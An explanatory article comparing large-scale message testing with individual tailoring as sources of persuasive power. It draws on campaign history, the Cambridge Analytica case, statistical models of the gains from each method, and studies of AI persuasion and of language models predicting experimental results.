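# Large-Scale Experiments and Individual Tailoring as Sources of Persuasive Power

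## What is the difference between testing messages on many people and tailoring them to one?

Message testing and tailoring are two ways of making persuasion more effective. In message testing, a sender compares messages in randomized experiments on many people and then uses the one that works best on average. In tailoring, the sender changes what a message says based on what they know about the individual recipient. Political campaigns, advertisers and online platforms use both, and researchers now study both in the AI systems behind chatbots. People have long disagreed about which gives a sender more influence.

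Suppose a campaign for a higher minimum wage has written ten messages and can send them to a million people. If it relies on testing, it first picks 110,000 of those people at random and randomly splits them into eleven groups of 10,000. Ten groups each get a different message, and the eleventh gets none. A few days later, the campaign asks everyone in the test whether they support the increase. Support might be 50 percent in the group that got no message, 51 percent in the group that got the weakest message and 54 percent in the group that got the strongest. The campaign then sends only the strongest message to the remaining 890,000 people, without needing to know anything about them as individuals.

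A campaign that tailors its messages starts instead with data about each recipient, such as their age, job, party registration and perhaps what they have clicked on. The owner of a corner shop gets the message about customers with more money to spend, and a cleaner gets the one about rent. The campaign may use all ten messages, or it may replace them with a million, one written for each person.

The testing campaign ran a randomized experiment, in which chance decides who gets each message and who gets none (the control group). This makes the groups similar before the messages go out, so any later gap too big to be luck must come from the messages. A message's persuasive effect is the difference in average opinion or behaviour between the people who received it and the control group, usually in percentage points. The strongest message here has an effect of 4 points. With 10,000 people in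 each group, the measured gap between two groups will typically be off by about 0.7 of a point because of luck; with 300, it would be off by about 4 points, as much as the whole effect.

In the example, a percentage point means that one more person in a hundred says yes, but it can also mean a one-point difference in an average rating. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had participants rate their agreement with political statements on a scale running to 100, then compared the average rating of people who had talked to an AI with that of a control group. A one-point difference on that measure could come from a few people changing their minds or from everyone moving one point.

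Most people know this kind of experiment as the A/B test, in which a company randomly shows users different versions of something and compares their responses. In *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, Kohavi, Tang and colleagues (2020) report that Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft run more than 20,000 experiments a year. Often, the comparison group in an A/B test sees the current version rather than nothing. Such a test shows which versions work better than others, but not how much any of them changes people's responses compared with seeing nothing. The response measured is usually a click, a sign-up or a purchase, because software records those automatically, while finding out whether someone's opinion has changed generally requires asking them.

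### Three practices that go by the name of targeting

A generic message is written or chosen without information about the individual recipient. Its natural opposite is a tailored message rather than a "targeted" one, because people use "targeted" for at least three different practices.

Audience selection means choosing who receives a message without changing the message. In 2008 Barack Obama's campaign gave every voter in the United States two scores, one for the probability of casting a ballot and one for the probability of supporting Obama, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Obama’s Team Used Big Data to Rally Voters* (2012). A campaign can use scores like these to decide which doors volunteers should knock on, and still have them say the same thing at every door.

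Another way to tailor messages is to choose, for each person, among messages that already exist. Druckman (2023), in *Persuasive Political Targeting*, describes an experiment by the political scientist Ben Tappin and colleagues that tested this approach. They first showed 26 messages about a policy to a large sample and worked out which message did best with each profile of age, party, moral values and other traits. They then gave new participants either the message that fitted their profile, the message that had done best overall, or an arbitrary one. This kind of tailoring requires a large experiment first, and that experiment also identifies the best generic message.

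Tailoring can mean writing a new message for each person, which used to cost too much to do for a million people. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) built a web application that inserted participants' own answers about their demographics and politics into the instructions for the AI model GPT-4, then showed each participant the resulting text.

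Druckman counts only matching messages to people as targeting and leaves out audience selection, since otherwise nearly all political persuasion would qualify. Other writers include both. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good*, for example, defines "micro-targeting" to cover selecting individuals by their personal data as well as giving them personalized material. The narrower sense is more useful for comparing the two methods. In that sense, microtargeting means using personal data to decide which message each person or small group receives.

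The distinction matters when classifying real campaigns. Issenberg (2012), a journalist who covered the spread of experiments in American politics, describes a 2010 Senate race in Missouri. The Democratic women's group EMILY's List mailed two different sets of leaflets to random samples of rural independent women, polled them, and looked at what distinguished the women persuaded by the more effective set. It could then search the voter file for more women like them. Most people would call this sophisticated use of personal data microtargeting. But EMILY's List used the experiment to choose a message and the data to decide who should receive it, without tailoring the message to each woman. If the programme worked, that would be little evidence about the effects of tailoring.

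### Where language models come in

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write a leaflet or hold a conversation. Its developers then give it further training, called post-training, to shape how it behaves, such as whether it follows instructions or how forcefully it argues. They can also train a reward model to predict an outcome they want, then use it to choose among another model's replies or to train that model.

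Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change at each turn. In new conversations, they had a language model draft at least 12 possible replies at each of its turns and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This resembles message testing, since the reactions of thousands of earlier people determine what the next person reads. But the team also trained a version that took in the participant's age, party, initial attitude and other details, which used data from many people to tailor replies to an individual.

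Conversation also blurs the line. If someone tells a chatbot that a higher minimum wage would close the local bakery, and it replies about small bakeries, the reply is tailored under a strict reading of the definition because it depends on something about that person. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly test only whether it helps to give the model extra information about the person, such as demographics or a statement of his or her views. Even if that extra information were found to add little, answering people's actual objections could still make a difference.

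### Where the two beliefs came from

Tactical Tech's *What is A/B testing?* traces the mathematics of A/B testing to the British statistician Ronald Fisher, who worked it out in the 1920s on crops and fertilizer. The method's reputation in politics owes much to a test the Obama campaign ran in December 2007 on the page that greeted visitors to its site. The campaign tested all 24 combinations of four buttons and six pictures or videos on 310,382 people. The staff had strongly favoured one of the videos, but every video did worse than every still image. The winning combination, a family photograph with a button reading "Learn More", got 11.6 percent of visitors to sign up, compared with 8.26 percent for the original page.

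Dan Siroker, then the campaign's director of analytics, later estimated in *Obama's $60 million dollar experiment* (Siroker, 2010) that the improvement had brought in about $60 million. He assumed that it held for the rest of the campaign, which gave 2.88 million extra email addresses, and multiplied these by the average donation of $21 per address. The sign-up rates were measured, but the $60 million is an extrapolation that assumes people who needed a better button to sign up gave as much as those who didn't. By 2010 Siroker was also selling testing software. The experiment is still impressive, but it measured sign-ups, and visitors to Obama's website had probably not come to have their minds changed.

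Obama's 2012 campaign tried to apply the same discipline to changing opinions. With help from the Analyst Institute, a Democratic research group, it mailed different arguments to randomly chosen voters and followed up with survey calls. Issenberg saw these "experiment-informed programs" as combining the two methods, because the analysts wanted to know both which message worked best and who had responded to it. Avi Feller, whom he interviewed, also saw a danger that analysts with enough variables can keep comparing groups, such as cat owners and dog owners, until they find a difference by chance.

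People still repeat the claim that Donald Trump's digital team ran 40,000 to 50,000 variants of its adverts a day during the 2016 campaign. Engadget relayed it from a Wired report a week after the election, in *Trump's Facebook focus helped him win the election* (2016). Gary Coby, who directed the campaign's digital advertising, called it "A/B testing on steroids". Brad Parscale, the digital director, put the daily average at 50,000 to 60,000 in an interview for CBS News' *Facebook "embeds," Russia and the Trump campaign's secret weapon*. Facebook staff counted 5.9 million versions over the campaign, compared with 66,000 for Hillary Clinton, in an internal paper that the Benton Institute's *Trump’s Campaign Said It Was Better at Facebook. Facebook Agrees* summarizes. That is about 54,000 a day over the roughly 110 days between the Republican convention and the election, so the campaign's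 figures seem to be of the right order of magnitude.

Parscale said in PBS's *Brad Parscale, Trump's 2020 Campaign Manager, Calls Facebook Ad Policy "A Gift"* that the team might write 50,000 adverts with only "very, very small nuances changed", such as the colour of a button, so the number doesn't measure how many different arguments the team made for Donald Trump. According to the Facebook paper, the team spread the versions that drew the most engagement, and 84 percent of the budget went on adverts that asked people to do something, such as donate. The campaign also tailored adverts. Parscale told CBS that next-door neighbours in Ohio could get adverts of the same design about tax, childcare or energy, depending on which issue each cared about. The campaign used both methods, and advocates of each claim it as an example.

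The belief in tailoring has a more sensational history. In November 2015, *We've modeled every personality of every voter in the United States* (Miller, 2015) relayed the journalist Liz Goodwin's interview with Alexander Nix, head of the data firm Cambridge Analytica. The title is the firm's boast. Mother Jones later recounted that in September 2016 Nix told a conference in New York that the firm had helped Senator Ted Cruz by dividing Iowa's caucus-goers into small groups by personality and the issues they cared about.

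The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described the method in its complaint against the company, *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019). The researcher Aleksandr Kogan paid people a few dollars to answer a survey and give an app access to their Facebook profiles. He used the answers to train an algorithm that predicted five personality traits, such as extraversion and neuroticism, from the pages a person had "liked". The app also collected the likes of these people's Facebook friends, who had not taken the survey, and the algorithm scored them too. The project reached 50 to 65 million friends through some 250,000 to 270,000 users. Kogan and the firm then matched the scores to voter records. The FTC later found that the company had obtained the data by deception.

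The profiles existed and the scandal was real, but it is unclear whether the profiles moved any votes. Parscale, who had hired the firm, told CBS that this sort of personality targeting doesn't work. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (2020), found that some of the firm's staff were uneasy about their leaders' claims.

### The two positions, and what would favour each

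People who think tailoring is the greater power argue that people hold different values and worry about different things, so an argument that wins over one person may bore or annoy another. A single message, however well tested, is then a compromise. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, treat the advantage of microtargeting as well established and describe the practice as playing on "personal vulnerabilities". *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* adds that even a small gain per person becomes substantial once a machine can write for everyone, and that fractions of a percentage point often decide elections. That is true, but scale helps a generic message just as much, so supporters of tailoring have to show that it persuades better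 than the best single message that everyone could have received.

The other side thinks people differ less than this in what persuades them. Hackenburg and Margetts cite research in which political messages tend to sway all kinds of people in broadly similar ways. If that is right, a good argument works on nearly everyone. The hard part is finding it, because professionals guess badly, as the Obama staff did when they loved those videos. A large experiment finds such an argument without personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues hold a version of this view about AI, that the persuasive power of current and near-future models will come more from post-training and from the instructions people give them than from personalization.

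Suppose the minimum-wage campaign has two messages, one about fairness and one about local shops, and half its recipients are under 40. The fairness message raises support by 4 points among the younger half and 2 among the older half. The shops message raises it by 1 point among the younger half and 4 among the older half. The fairness message therefore averages 3 points and the shops message 2.5, so a campaign that tests both and sends the better one to everyone gains 3 points. A campaign that matches the message to age gains 4. Choosing between the messages at random would gain 2.75 points on average, so testing adds only a quarter of a point, and matching adds a further full point.

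If the shops message instead moves both old and young people by 1 point, and everything else stays the same, the coin toss gives 2 points and testing gives 3. Matching also gives 3, because the fairness message is now better for both age groups. The groups still differ in how far the fairness message moves them, which might help the campaign decide whom to write to, but not what to write.

Evidence supports tailoring if it shows that messages rank differently for different kinds of people, and that a sender can predict those differences from data available beforehand. It supports testing if messages differ a good deal in their average effect but rank much the same whoever reads them. The cleanest way to compare the two approaches is to assign people at random to a control group, an arbitrary message, the best generic message or a tailored one. Some studies compare a tailored message only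 with a deliberately mismatched one, such as an extravert's advert shown to an introvert. This exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, because no sensible campaign would send the mismatched advert.

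## When should testing beat tailoring, and when the reverse?

How much a campaign gains from testing or tailoring depends on where the differences in persuasive effect come from. For example, the fairness message moved younger people by 4 points and older people by 2, while the shops message moved younger people by 1 and older people by 4. The average of the four effects is 2.75 points. The fairness message does 0.25 points better than that across both age groups, and the shops message 0.25 worse. Older people move 0.25 points more than average across the two messages, and younger people 0.25 less. From these averages, you would expect the fairness message to move younger people by 2.75 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 2.75 points, but it moved them by 4. The extra 1.25 points come from pairing younger people with the fairness message. The other three pairings also differ from their expected effects by 1.25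 points, up or down.

The same split works for any number of people and messages:

effect = overall average + message part + person part + person-by-message part

Message testing is a search for a message with a high message part. Tailoring uses the person-by-message part, which statisticians call an interaction. Audience selection uses the person part. For example, a campaign that can afford leaflets for only half the people should post them to older people. If the campaign writes to everyone, it gains nothing from the person part, because that part is the same whichever message a person gets.

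Whether testing beats tailoring depends mostly on two standard deviations. The message spread, τ, measures how far the message parts typically lie from zero, and σ is the same measure for the person-by-message parts.

Other differences between people are easily mistaken for σ. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) gives a medical example. Some patients have higher blood pressure than others, and some respond better to beta-blockers while others respond better to another drug, but a doctor choosing between the drugs can use only the differences in which drug works better. To isolate those differences, the doctor has to give the same patient each drug more than once, which works if the effects wear off. A campaign can hardly do this, since someone who has read one leaflet may read the next one differently. It has to compare groups of similar people,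 so it can use only the part of σ that is associated with traits it has on record.

### The gain from picking the best of several messages

Suppose first that a campaign has M messages and a perfect test. If the message parts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best one will lie an average of E(M) standard deviations above the mean. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the expected distance between the highest and lowest of a set of normal draws, and by symmetry E(M) is half that distance. E(M) is 0.56 for two messages, 1.54 for ten, 2.25 for fifty and 2.51 for a hundred. A perfect test of ten messages therefore gains 1.54τ over picking one at random.

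Real tests contain luck. Let r be the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variance in measured effects that reflects true differences between messages:

r = τ² / (τ² + variance of the sampling error)

The measured effects then have a standard deviation of τ/√r, which is larger than the true value, τ. The best estimate of a message's true lead over the average is r times its measured lead. These estimates have a standard deviation of r × τ/√r = √r × τ, so picking the message with the highest estimate gains E(M) × √r × τ on average. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2018) derives the same result for two versions of an advert or web page.

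Because the gain from testing is proportional to the square root of r, an imprecise test can still capture most of the possible gain. If people answer yes or no and 10,000 of them see each message, the sampling error for each group is about half a point. If τ is also half a point, r is 0.5. By Feit and Berman's formula for the error rate, a campaign choosing between two messages with such a test would pick the worse one a quarter of the time. It would still get 71 percent of the gain from a perfect test, because most of the mistakes happen when the two messages are nearly equal. Feit and Berman calculate that the most profitable test is much smaller than the one recommended for reaching statistical significance. For a website expecting 100,000 visitors, the most profitable test shows each of two pages to 2,284 people, compared with 18,468 under the usual standard.

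For tailoring, let R be the share of the person-by-message variance that the campaign can really predict from personal data. The predictions have a standard deviation of √R × σ, and giving each person the message with the highest prediction gains E(M) × √R × σ. A campaign that uses both methods adds the two predictions together before choosing. If they are independent, their variances add:

gain = E(M) × √(rτ² + Rσ²)

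Now put in some numbers. Let the average effect be 1.2 points and τ be 0.5, roughly what researchers have estimated for adverts in American races below the presidency in 2020. Let σ also be 0.5, which gives neither method a head start. With ten messages, an r of 0.5 and an R of 0.1:

- testing alone gains 1.54 × √(0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.54 points
- tailoring alone gains 1.54 × √(0.1 × 0.25) ≈ 0.24 points
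- both together gain 1.54 × √(0.125 + 0.025) ≈ 0.60 points

If the campaign tests its messages, it can expect an effect of about 1.74 points instead of 1.2. Tailoring as well would add only about 0.05 points, compared with 0.24 if it tailored without testing. The two gains don't fully add up because each person can receive only one message, and the message that suits someone best is often not the one that does best overall. The campaign therefore has to give up some of one advantage to get the other.

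### What would make tailoring win

E(M) multiplies the gains from both methods, so it drops out when you compare them. Tailoring alone beats testing alone when Rσ² is larger than rτ². With equal spreads and an r of 0.5, personal data would have to predict more than half of the person-by-message variance for tailoring to win. If σ is twice τ, that threshold falls to an eighth. The table keeps τ and r at 0.5 and varies the rest. Gains are in points, and the last column shows what tailoring adds to testing, calculated before rounding.

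| σ | R | Messages | Testing alone | Tailoring alone | Both | Added by tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.97 | 0.08 |

Tailoring can therefore do worse than testing even when people differ a lot in which message suits them, if nobody can tell in advance which message suits whom. Hewitt (2022), in *What's at stake in political messaging?*, drew on large online experiments and found that one message may be many times more effective than another with the same goal. Messages written for particular subgroups had mixed results across issues. These findings suggest a large τ relative to the average effect and a low R for anyone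 who relies on theory to match messages to people, but they don't show that σ is small.

Having more messages helps both methods, but with diminishing returns. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* puts E(M) at about 4.9 for a million messages, little more than three times the multiplier for ten. Adding messages also leaves fewer people to test each one, unless the test grows too. The table holds r fixed, which for a hundred messages means testing on a million people. If the campaign can test on only 100,000 people, each of the hundred messages gets 1,000, r falls to about 0.09, and the gain from testing drops to 0.38 points, less than the campaign would get from ten messages.

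This comparison depends on assumptions that could be wrong in either direction. If a few messages are far better than a bell curve would allow, the gain from testing is larger than the formula gives. If the ten messages are variants of two or three arguments, they are not independent and count as fewer than ten. The formula also assumes that the person-by-message parts are independent of each other and of the message parts, that the people in the test resemble those who get the message later, and that effects haven't changed in between. It leaves out the persuasion lost during the test, when most people get a message that isn't the best. It also treats the messages as given. Writing a new one for each person in effect adds candidates, and R then depends on how well the writer guesses what will suit that person.

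### Why it takes more people to learn who responds to what

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman works out how much harder interactions are to measure than average effects. Suppose half of N people see message A, the other half see message B, and individual answers have a standard deviation of s. Each message's average comes from N/2 people, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error (the typical error due to luck) of 2s/√N. Measuring whether that difference varies between two equally large groups, such as men and women, takes four averages, each from N/4 people. The standard error of this comparison is 4s/√N, twice as large.

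Gelman then supposes that the interaction is half the size of the average gap, as when the gap is 25 in one group and 15 in the other. Since its error is also twice as large, the interaction is four times harder to detect. Errors shrink only with the square root of the sample size, so the experiment needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average gap. With the original sample, an experiment that has an 80 percent chance of detecting the average gap has a 10 percent chance of detecting the interaction. The interactions that do pass the usual threshold for significance are overestimated by a factor of more than three on average.

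The number 16 depends on that assumption about size. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* also stresses that the answer varies with the shape of the interaction, but adds that interactions are often modest. With only two messages, this dependence on size favours tailoring. A campaign should send different messages to men and women only if the better message for one group is the worse one for the other, which requires an interaction more than twice the average gap between the messages. By Gelman's arithmetic, an interaction that large takes no more people to detect than the average gap does. The interactions that need 16 times the sample are too small to change what the campaign sends.

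With ten messages this reprieve mostly disappears, because the leading messages are so close together that a small difference between groups can change their order. In the worked example, suppose one yes-or-no trait splits the public in half and accounts for a tenth of the person-by-message variance. A typical message then does about 0.16 points better than expected in one half and 0.16 worse in the other, a difference of 0.32. With 10,000 people per message, the campaign would measure that difference with a standard error of one point. Its usable R from the trait would therefore be only about 0.01, and tailoring would add 0.005 points to the gain from testing instead of 0.05. To measure the trait's role as reliably as it measures the messages, the campaign would need 100,000 people per message, or a million in all, and with more traits it would have more differences to estimate.

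### Why winning messages look better than they are

The message that scores highest in a test has usually had some good luck as well. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. In their simplest case, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, ten options are equally good and the winner's estimate is on average too high by 1.54 times the standard error. The problem shrinks as the true differences between the options grow, because luck then has less effect on which one wins.

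In the worked example, the winning message will show an effect of about 2.29 points in the test, but its true effect will be about 1.74. The truly best of the ten messages, which may be a different one, has an effect of about 1.97. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of this overestimation, often called the winner's curse. Here it is 0.54 points relative to the winner's own true effect and 0.32 relative to that of the truly best message. The 0.54 figure is the relevant one for a campaign that wants to predict how well its chosen message will work.

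The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls the estimate back towards what similar messages have achieved. Multiplying the winner's measured lead of 1.09 points by r gives the correct 0.54. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) develops a version for companies that run many A/B tests, adjusting the amount of shrinkage to each experiment. If every message had the same number of readers, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the campaign still chose the right message given what it knew, and only its forecast was wrong. In large tests, the forecast may be good even without shrinkage. Each of the 24 combinations on the Obama campaign's sign-up page had nearly 13,000 visitors, so luck in picking the winner could explain only about half a point of a 3.3-point improvement.

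Tailoring has a worse form of the problem. Analysts who evaluate a tailored campaign from existing data often use a model to predict how each person would have responded to a message they never received. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated matching refugees to cities in a world where no way of matching could beat chance, and the standard evaluation method still estimated employment gains of around 60 percent. They also found 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 of them relied on that kind of evaluation. They prove that the obvious fix, splitting the data so that one model chooses and another evaluates, can also fail because both models may make the same mistakes about the same people.

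Refugee placement is very different from persuasion, but the same objection applies to any estimate of tailoring's gains that rests on predicted responses. Message testing avoids this problem because the average response in a fresh random sample is an unbiased estimate. Tailoring can also be tested fairly by assigning messages at random, then looking only at the people who happened to get the message the model would have chosen for them. With ten messages, that is one person in ten.

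### Tailoring starts with a test

A campaign that matches messages to people by their actual responses must first run a large randomized experiment, as Tappin and colleagues did with 26 messages. In *Does Microtargeting Work?*, Jacobs-Harukawa ran both the experiment and the matching on 28 October 2020, a few days before the American presidential election. First, 1,500 people each saw one of five adverts against Joe Biden, chosen at random, with about 300 people per advert. Jacobs-Harukawa used their answers to train a model to predict how someone of a given age, party and so on would rate Biden after each advert. Another 900 people then saw the advert the model picked for them.

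The analysis, like the formula, splits the resulting gain into two parts. The model could produce "better advertisements" by showing the strong ones more often, and "better allocations" by giving each person the right one. Among 586 people who had no party and had not yet voted, dislike of Biden was 8.7 points higher with tailoring than with random adverts, and 98 percent of that difference came from better allocations. Tailoring had no clear effect on partisans.

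This apparently strong result for tailoring comes from adverts that Jacobs-Harukawa deliberately chose because they were aimed at different audiences, with none likely to beat the rest overall. That choice made τ small and σ large. The 8.7-point estimate is probably also too high, because it comes from a small subgroup and only two of the nine combinations of party group and outcome reached significance. Gelman's arithmetic predicts exaggerated estimates under these conditions.

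A sender could skip the first stage and match people to messages by theory, but would risk the mixed results that Hewitt found. Even then, the sender would need an experiment to learn whether the theory was right. Testing does not depend on tailoring in the same way, because a campaign that just wants the best generic message can run its test without recording anyone's age or party.

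## How much do campaigns gain by testing their messages?

The average effect of 1.2 points and the message spread of 0.5 in the worked example are estimates from real adverts. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) derived them from 146 experiments that 51 American campaigns ran on the testing platform Swayable around the 2018 and 2020 elections. The experiments covered 617 video adverts and more than 500,000 respondents. Campaigns usually keep such results private and have reasons to publish only some of them. Swayable's contracts allowed it to share the data whatever the outcome, so the team could analyse every test of an advert for or against a candidate.

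Each respondent watched either one of the campaign's adverts or, in the control group, a public service film on a subject such as texting while driving. They then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the team rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 100. To find the message spread, the team estimated how much variation chance alone would produce and treated the rest as true differences. The last column of the table uses the formula to calculate the gain from testing ten adverts with 10,000 viewers each.

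| Races | Average effect (points) | Message spread (points) | 95% interval for the spread | Spread ÷ average | Gain from testing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 to 2.0 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 to 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidency | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.3 |

The article's text gives the 2018 spread as 1.5 points, but the detailed results give 1.42. Hewitt and colleagues put the ratio of spread to average effect at 0.51 on average, so it is common for an advert to be 50% more or less effective than the typical one. The ratios were lower for votes in 2020 and higher for how favourably people saw the candidate.

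The estimated spread in message effects for the down-ballot 2020 races is imprecise. Testing would waste money if the true spread were zero, but the same test would gain about 1.1 points if the spread were at the top of the interval.

### Can campaigns tell in advance what will work?

Research assistants rated every advert on features that academics or consultants consider important, such as whether it was negative, stirred up anger, gave facts about policy or used ordinary people as messengers. A feature predicted success consistently across elections in only one of 39 tests. "Pushier" adverts made people view the candidate more favourably in both sets of 2020 races, but had no such consistent effect on votes. The raters also agreed poorly on how pushy the adverts were.

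Together, the main features explained up to about a third of the variation within a single set of races. But the features associated with success in 2018 were not associated with it in 2020. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that campaigns may have no substitute for testing their own adverts in each election.

Political professionals struggle to recognise which messages will persuade people. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, asked 1,524 people who work in politics and 21,247 laypeople to predict the effects of 172 messages about 21 issues. Both groups did barely better than chance. According to Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin*, 83 percent of the professionals had spent more than six years in politics and 91 percent had helped develop messages.

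Even a perfect forecaster would not have scored 100 percent, because luck decides some tests. With a reliability of 0.5, someone who knew which of two messages was better would agree with the result only three times in four. Professionals may also be good at rejecting terrible ideas before anyone tests them, which this kind of study can't detect. But once they have a set of plausible messages, their opinion of which is best seems to be of little use. *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?*, by the testing company Grow Progress, notes that only 53 percent of the professionals said they often used rigorous testing. The company has an obvious interest in promoting testing, but its advice to test some messages that practitioners' instincts reject is sound, because a more varied set of messages is likely to differ more in persuasiveness.

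The effects of website design are even less predictable. Hewitt and colleagues cite an analysis by Berman and Van den Bulte of 4,964 website experiments, in which effects averaged −0.001 standard deviations, with a standard deviation of 0.043. On a page where 10 percent of visitors click, 0.043 is about 1.3 percentage points. On the same scale, the effects of political adverts had a standard deviation of about 0.03 in 2018 and 0.01 or less in 2020.

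These figures are not quite comparable. If the website tests compared a new version with an existing one, as A/B tests often do, both versions contribute to the variation. Correcting for this lowers the website figure to about 0.03, and it would be lower still if some of the variation is due to chance. The averages differ more clearly. A campaign that tests nothing still gets the effect of an average advert, while a company that adopts untested website changes gains nothing on average, so its whole gain comes from testing.

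### What testing is worth in votes

Hewitt and colleagues used their results to simulate a typical Senate campaign. They expected adverts to have much smaller effects on television than in a survey that asks for people's opinions straight after the video. They therefore started from an earlier estimate, by Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, that television advertising wins one net vote for every $200. From the surveys they took only the relative differences between adverts. An advert that does 50 percent better than average in a survey wins a vote for every $133 in the simulation, which works as follows:

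1. The campaign decides how many adverts to make, at $15,000 each, and how many people to test them on, at $2.50 each.
2. The computer gives each advert a true effect, using a spread of 0.51 times the average, and adds as much luck as a test of that size would involve.
3. The campaign picks the advert with the highest measured effect and spends the rest of its budget on showing it.
4. The computer counts the votes, using the advert's true effect.

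The team simulated 10,000 experiments for each combination of the number of adverts and the number of test subjects to find which won the most votes. With budgets between $500,000 and $5 million, the best plan was to spend 10 to 13 percent of the budget on making and testing adverts. If the spread in effects between adverts were about as large as the average effect, the best share would be 13 to 17 percent. If the spread were only a hundredth of the average effect, the best plan would be not to test at all.

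A campaign with $1 million would win 5,000 votes without testing and 1,581 more with it, while a campaign with $5 million would win 25,000 without testing and 15,197 more with it. Five times the money therefore brings almost ten times the gain from testing, because a test costs the same however many people later see the winning advert. If each campaign spent 12 percent of its budget on testing, for example, the smaller one could pay for four adverts and 24,000 test subjects, and the larger one for twenty adverts and 120,000 subjects. Based on the vote totals, the smaller campaign finds an advert about 1.5 times as effective as the average, and the larger campaign finds one about 1.8 times as effective. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that experiments make money more influential in elections.

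The simulation probably overstates the gain from testing. It assumes that the campaign spends everything on one advert and that the last dollar wins as many votes as the first. It also leaves out the opponent, who can run tests too. If two equally rich campaigns both test their adverts, their gains will largely cancel out. The larger campaign's gain would drop from 15,197 votes to a little over 10,000 if the ratio were 0.40, as found for votes in 2020, instead of 0.51.

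Real campaigns also test on a smaller scale. The experiments in the archive averaged about four adverts each, with about 650 people per group. If those people gave yes-or-no answers, the sampling error for each advert would be about 2 points, four times the 0.5-point spread between adverts. A finer rating scale and background questions about party reduce the error, but even if they halved it, picking the advert that tested best out of four would gain only about 0.23 points.

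### Do the winners of surveys win votes?

The vote estimates in the simulation depend on the assumption that an advert twice as effective as another in a survey is also twice as effective on television, even though both effects are much smaller there. But some adverts may have a strong effect that fades within days, while others have a weaker effect that lasts until the election. If so, a campaign that surveyed people straight after they watched the video would choose the wrong advert.

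The gains from testing depend on the correlation between an advert's effect in a survey and its effect in the field. Suppose that adverts' effects vary as much in the field as in surveys, relative to the average effect, but that the correlation is only 0.5. The $5 million campaign would then gain about 6,100 votes from testing, instead of the 15,197 in the simulation. Testing would win that campaign more votes than spending the same money on airtime as long as the correlation was above about 0.17. For the $1 million campaign, the correlation would have to be above about 0.28.

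Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of whether the adverts that do best in surveys also do best in the field, which would require measuring the effects of many different adverts there. They cite a review by O'Keefe, which found that the messages that do best in surveys also tend to do best at changing behaviour, and work by Coppock and Green, which found a close match between laboratory and field results. They also reanalysed experiments that tested policy adverts twice, six months apart, and found that the adverts that did better in the first test tended to do better in the second. Both tests were surveys, but the result suggests that an advert that does better at first usually continues to do better for the length of a campaign.

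All 617 adverts supported a Democrat or attacked a Republican, and nearly all the clients were Democratic or left-leaning groups. Republican adverts may vary more or less than these. The archive also leaves out scripts that campaigns rejected, which may vary more. Four of the article's eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, which sells the kind of test the article recommends. The other four analysed the data, following plans they had registered in advance, under an agreement that let them publish whatever they found. One of them, Luke Hewitt, worked for Swayable in 2020.

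### Can a language model predict the result?

A campaign could skip testing its messages if a language model could predict which one would win. In an early version of this idea, the 2024 working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used GPT-4 to simulate how various Americans would answer survey questions after reading each message. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated answers to two messages. Across 70 real survey experiments, the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects.

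*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), the final version, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 predicted the effects about as accurately as pooled human forecasts. It also did well on studies that were not public before its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, says its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. He adds that combining its forecasts with people's worked better than using either alone.

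Pooling many forecasts cancels out individual mistakes, which is one reason people forecast well here even though political professionals barely beat chance. Another is that the 70 experiments covered many subjects, and it is easier to tell a large effect from a small one across different subjects than to choose among ten adverts for the same candidate. Ashokkumar and colleagues also looked at 15 "megastudies", large experiments that each compare many ways of achieving the same aim, which is closer to a campaign's problem. The correlations were lower there, but still about as high as those for experts' pooled forecasts.

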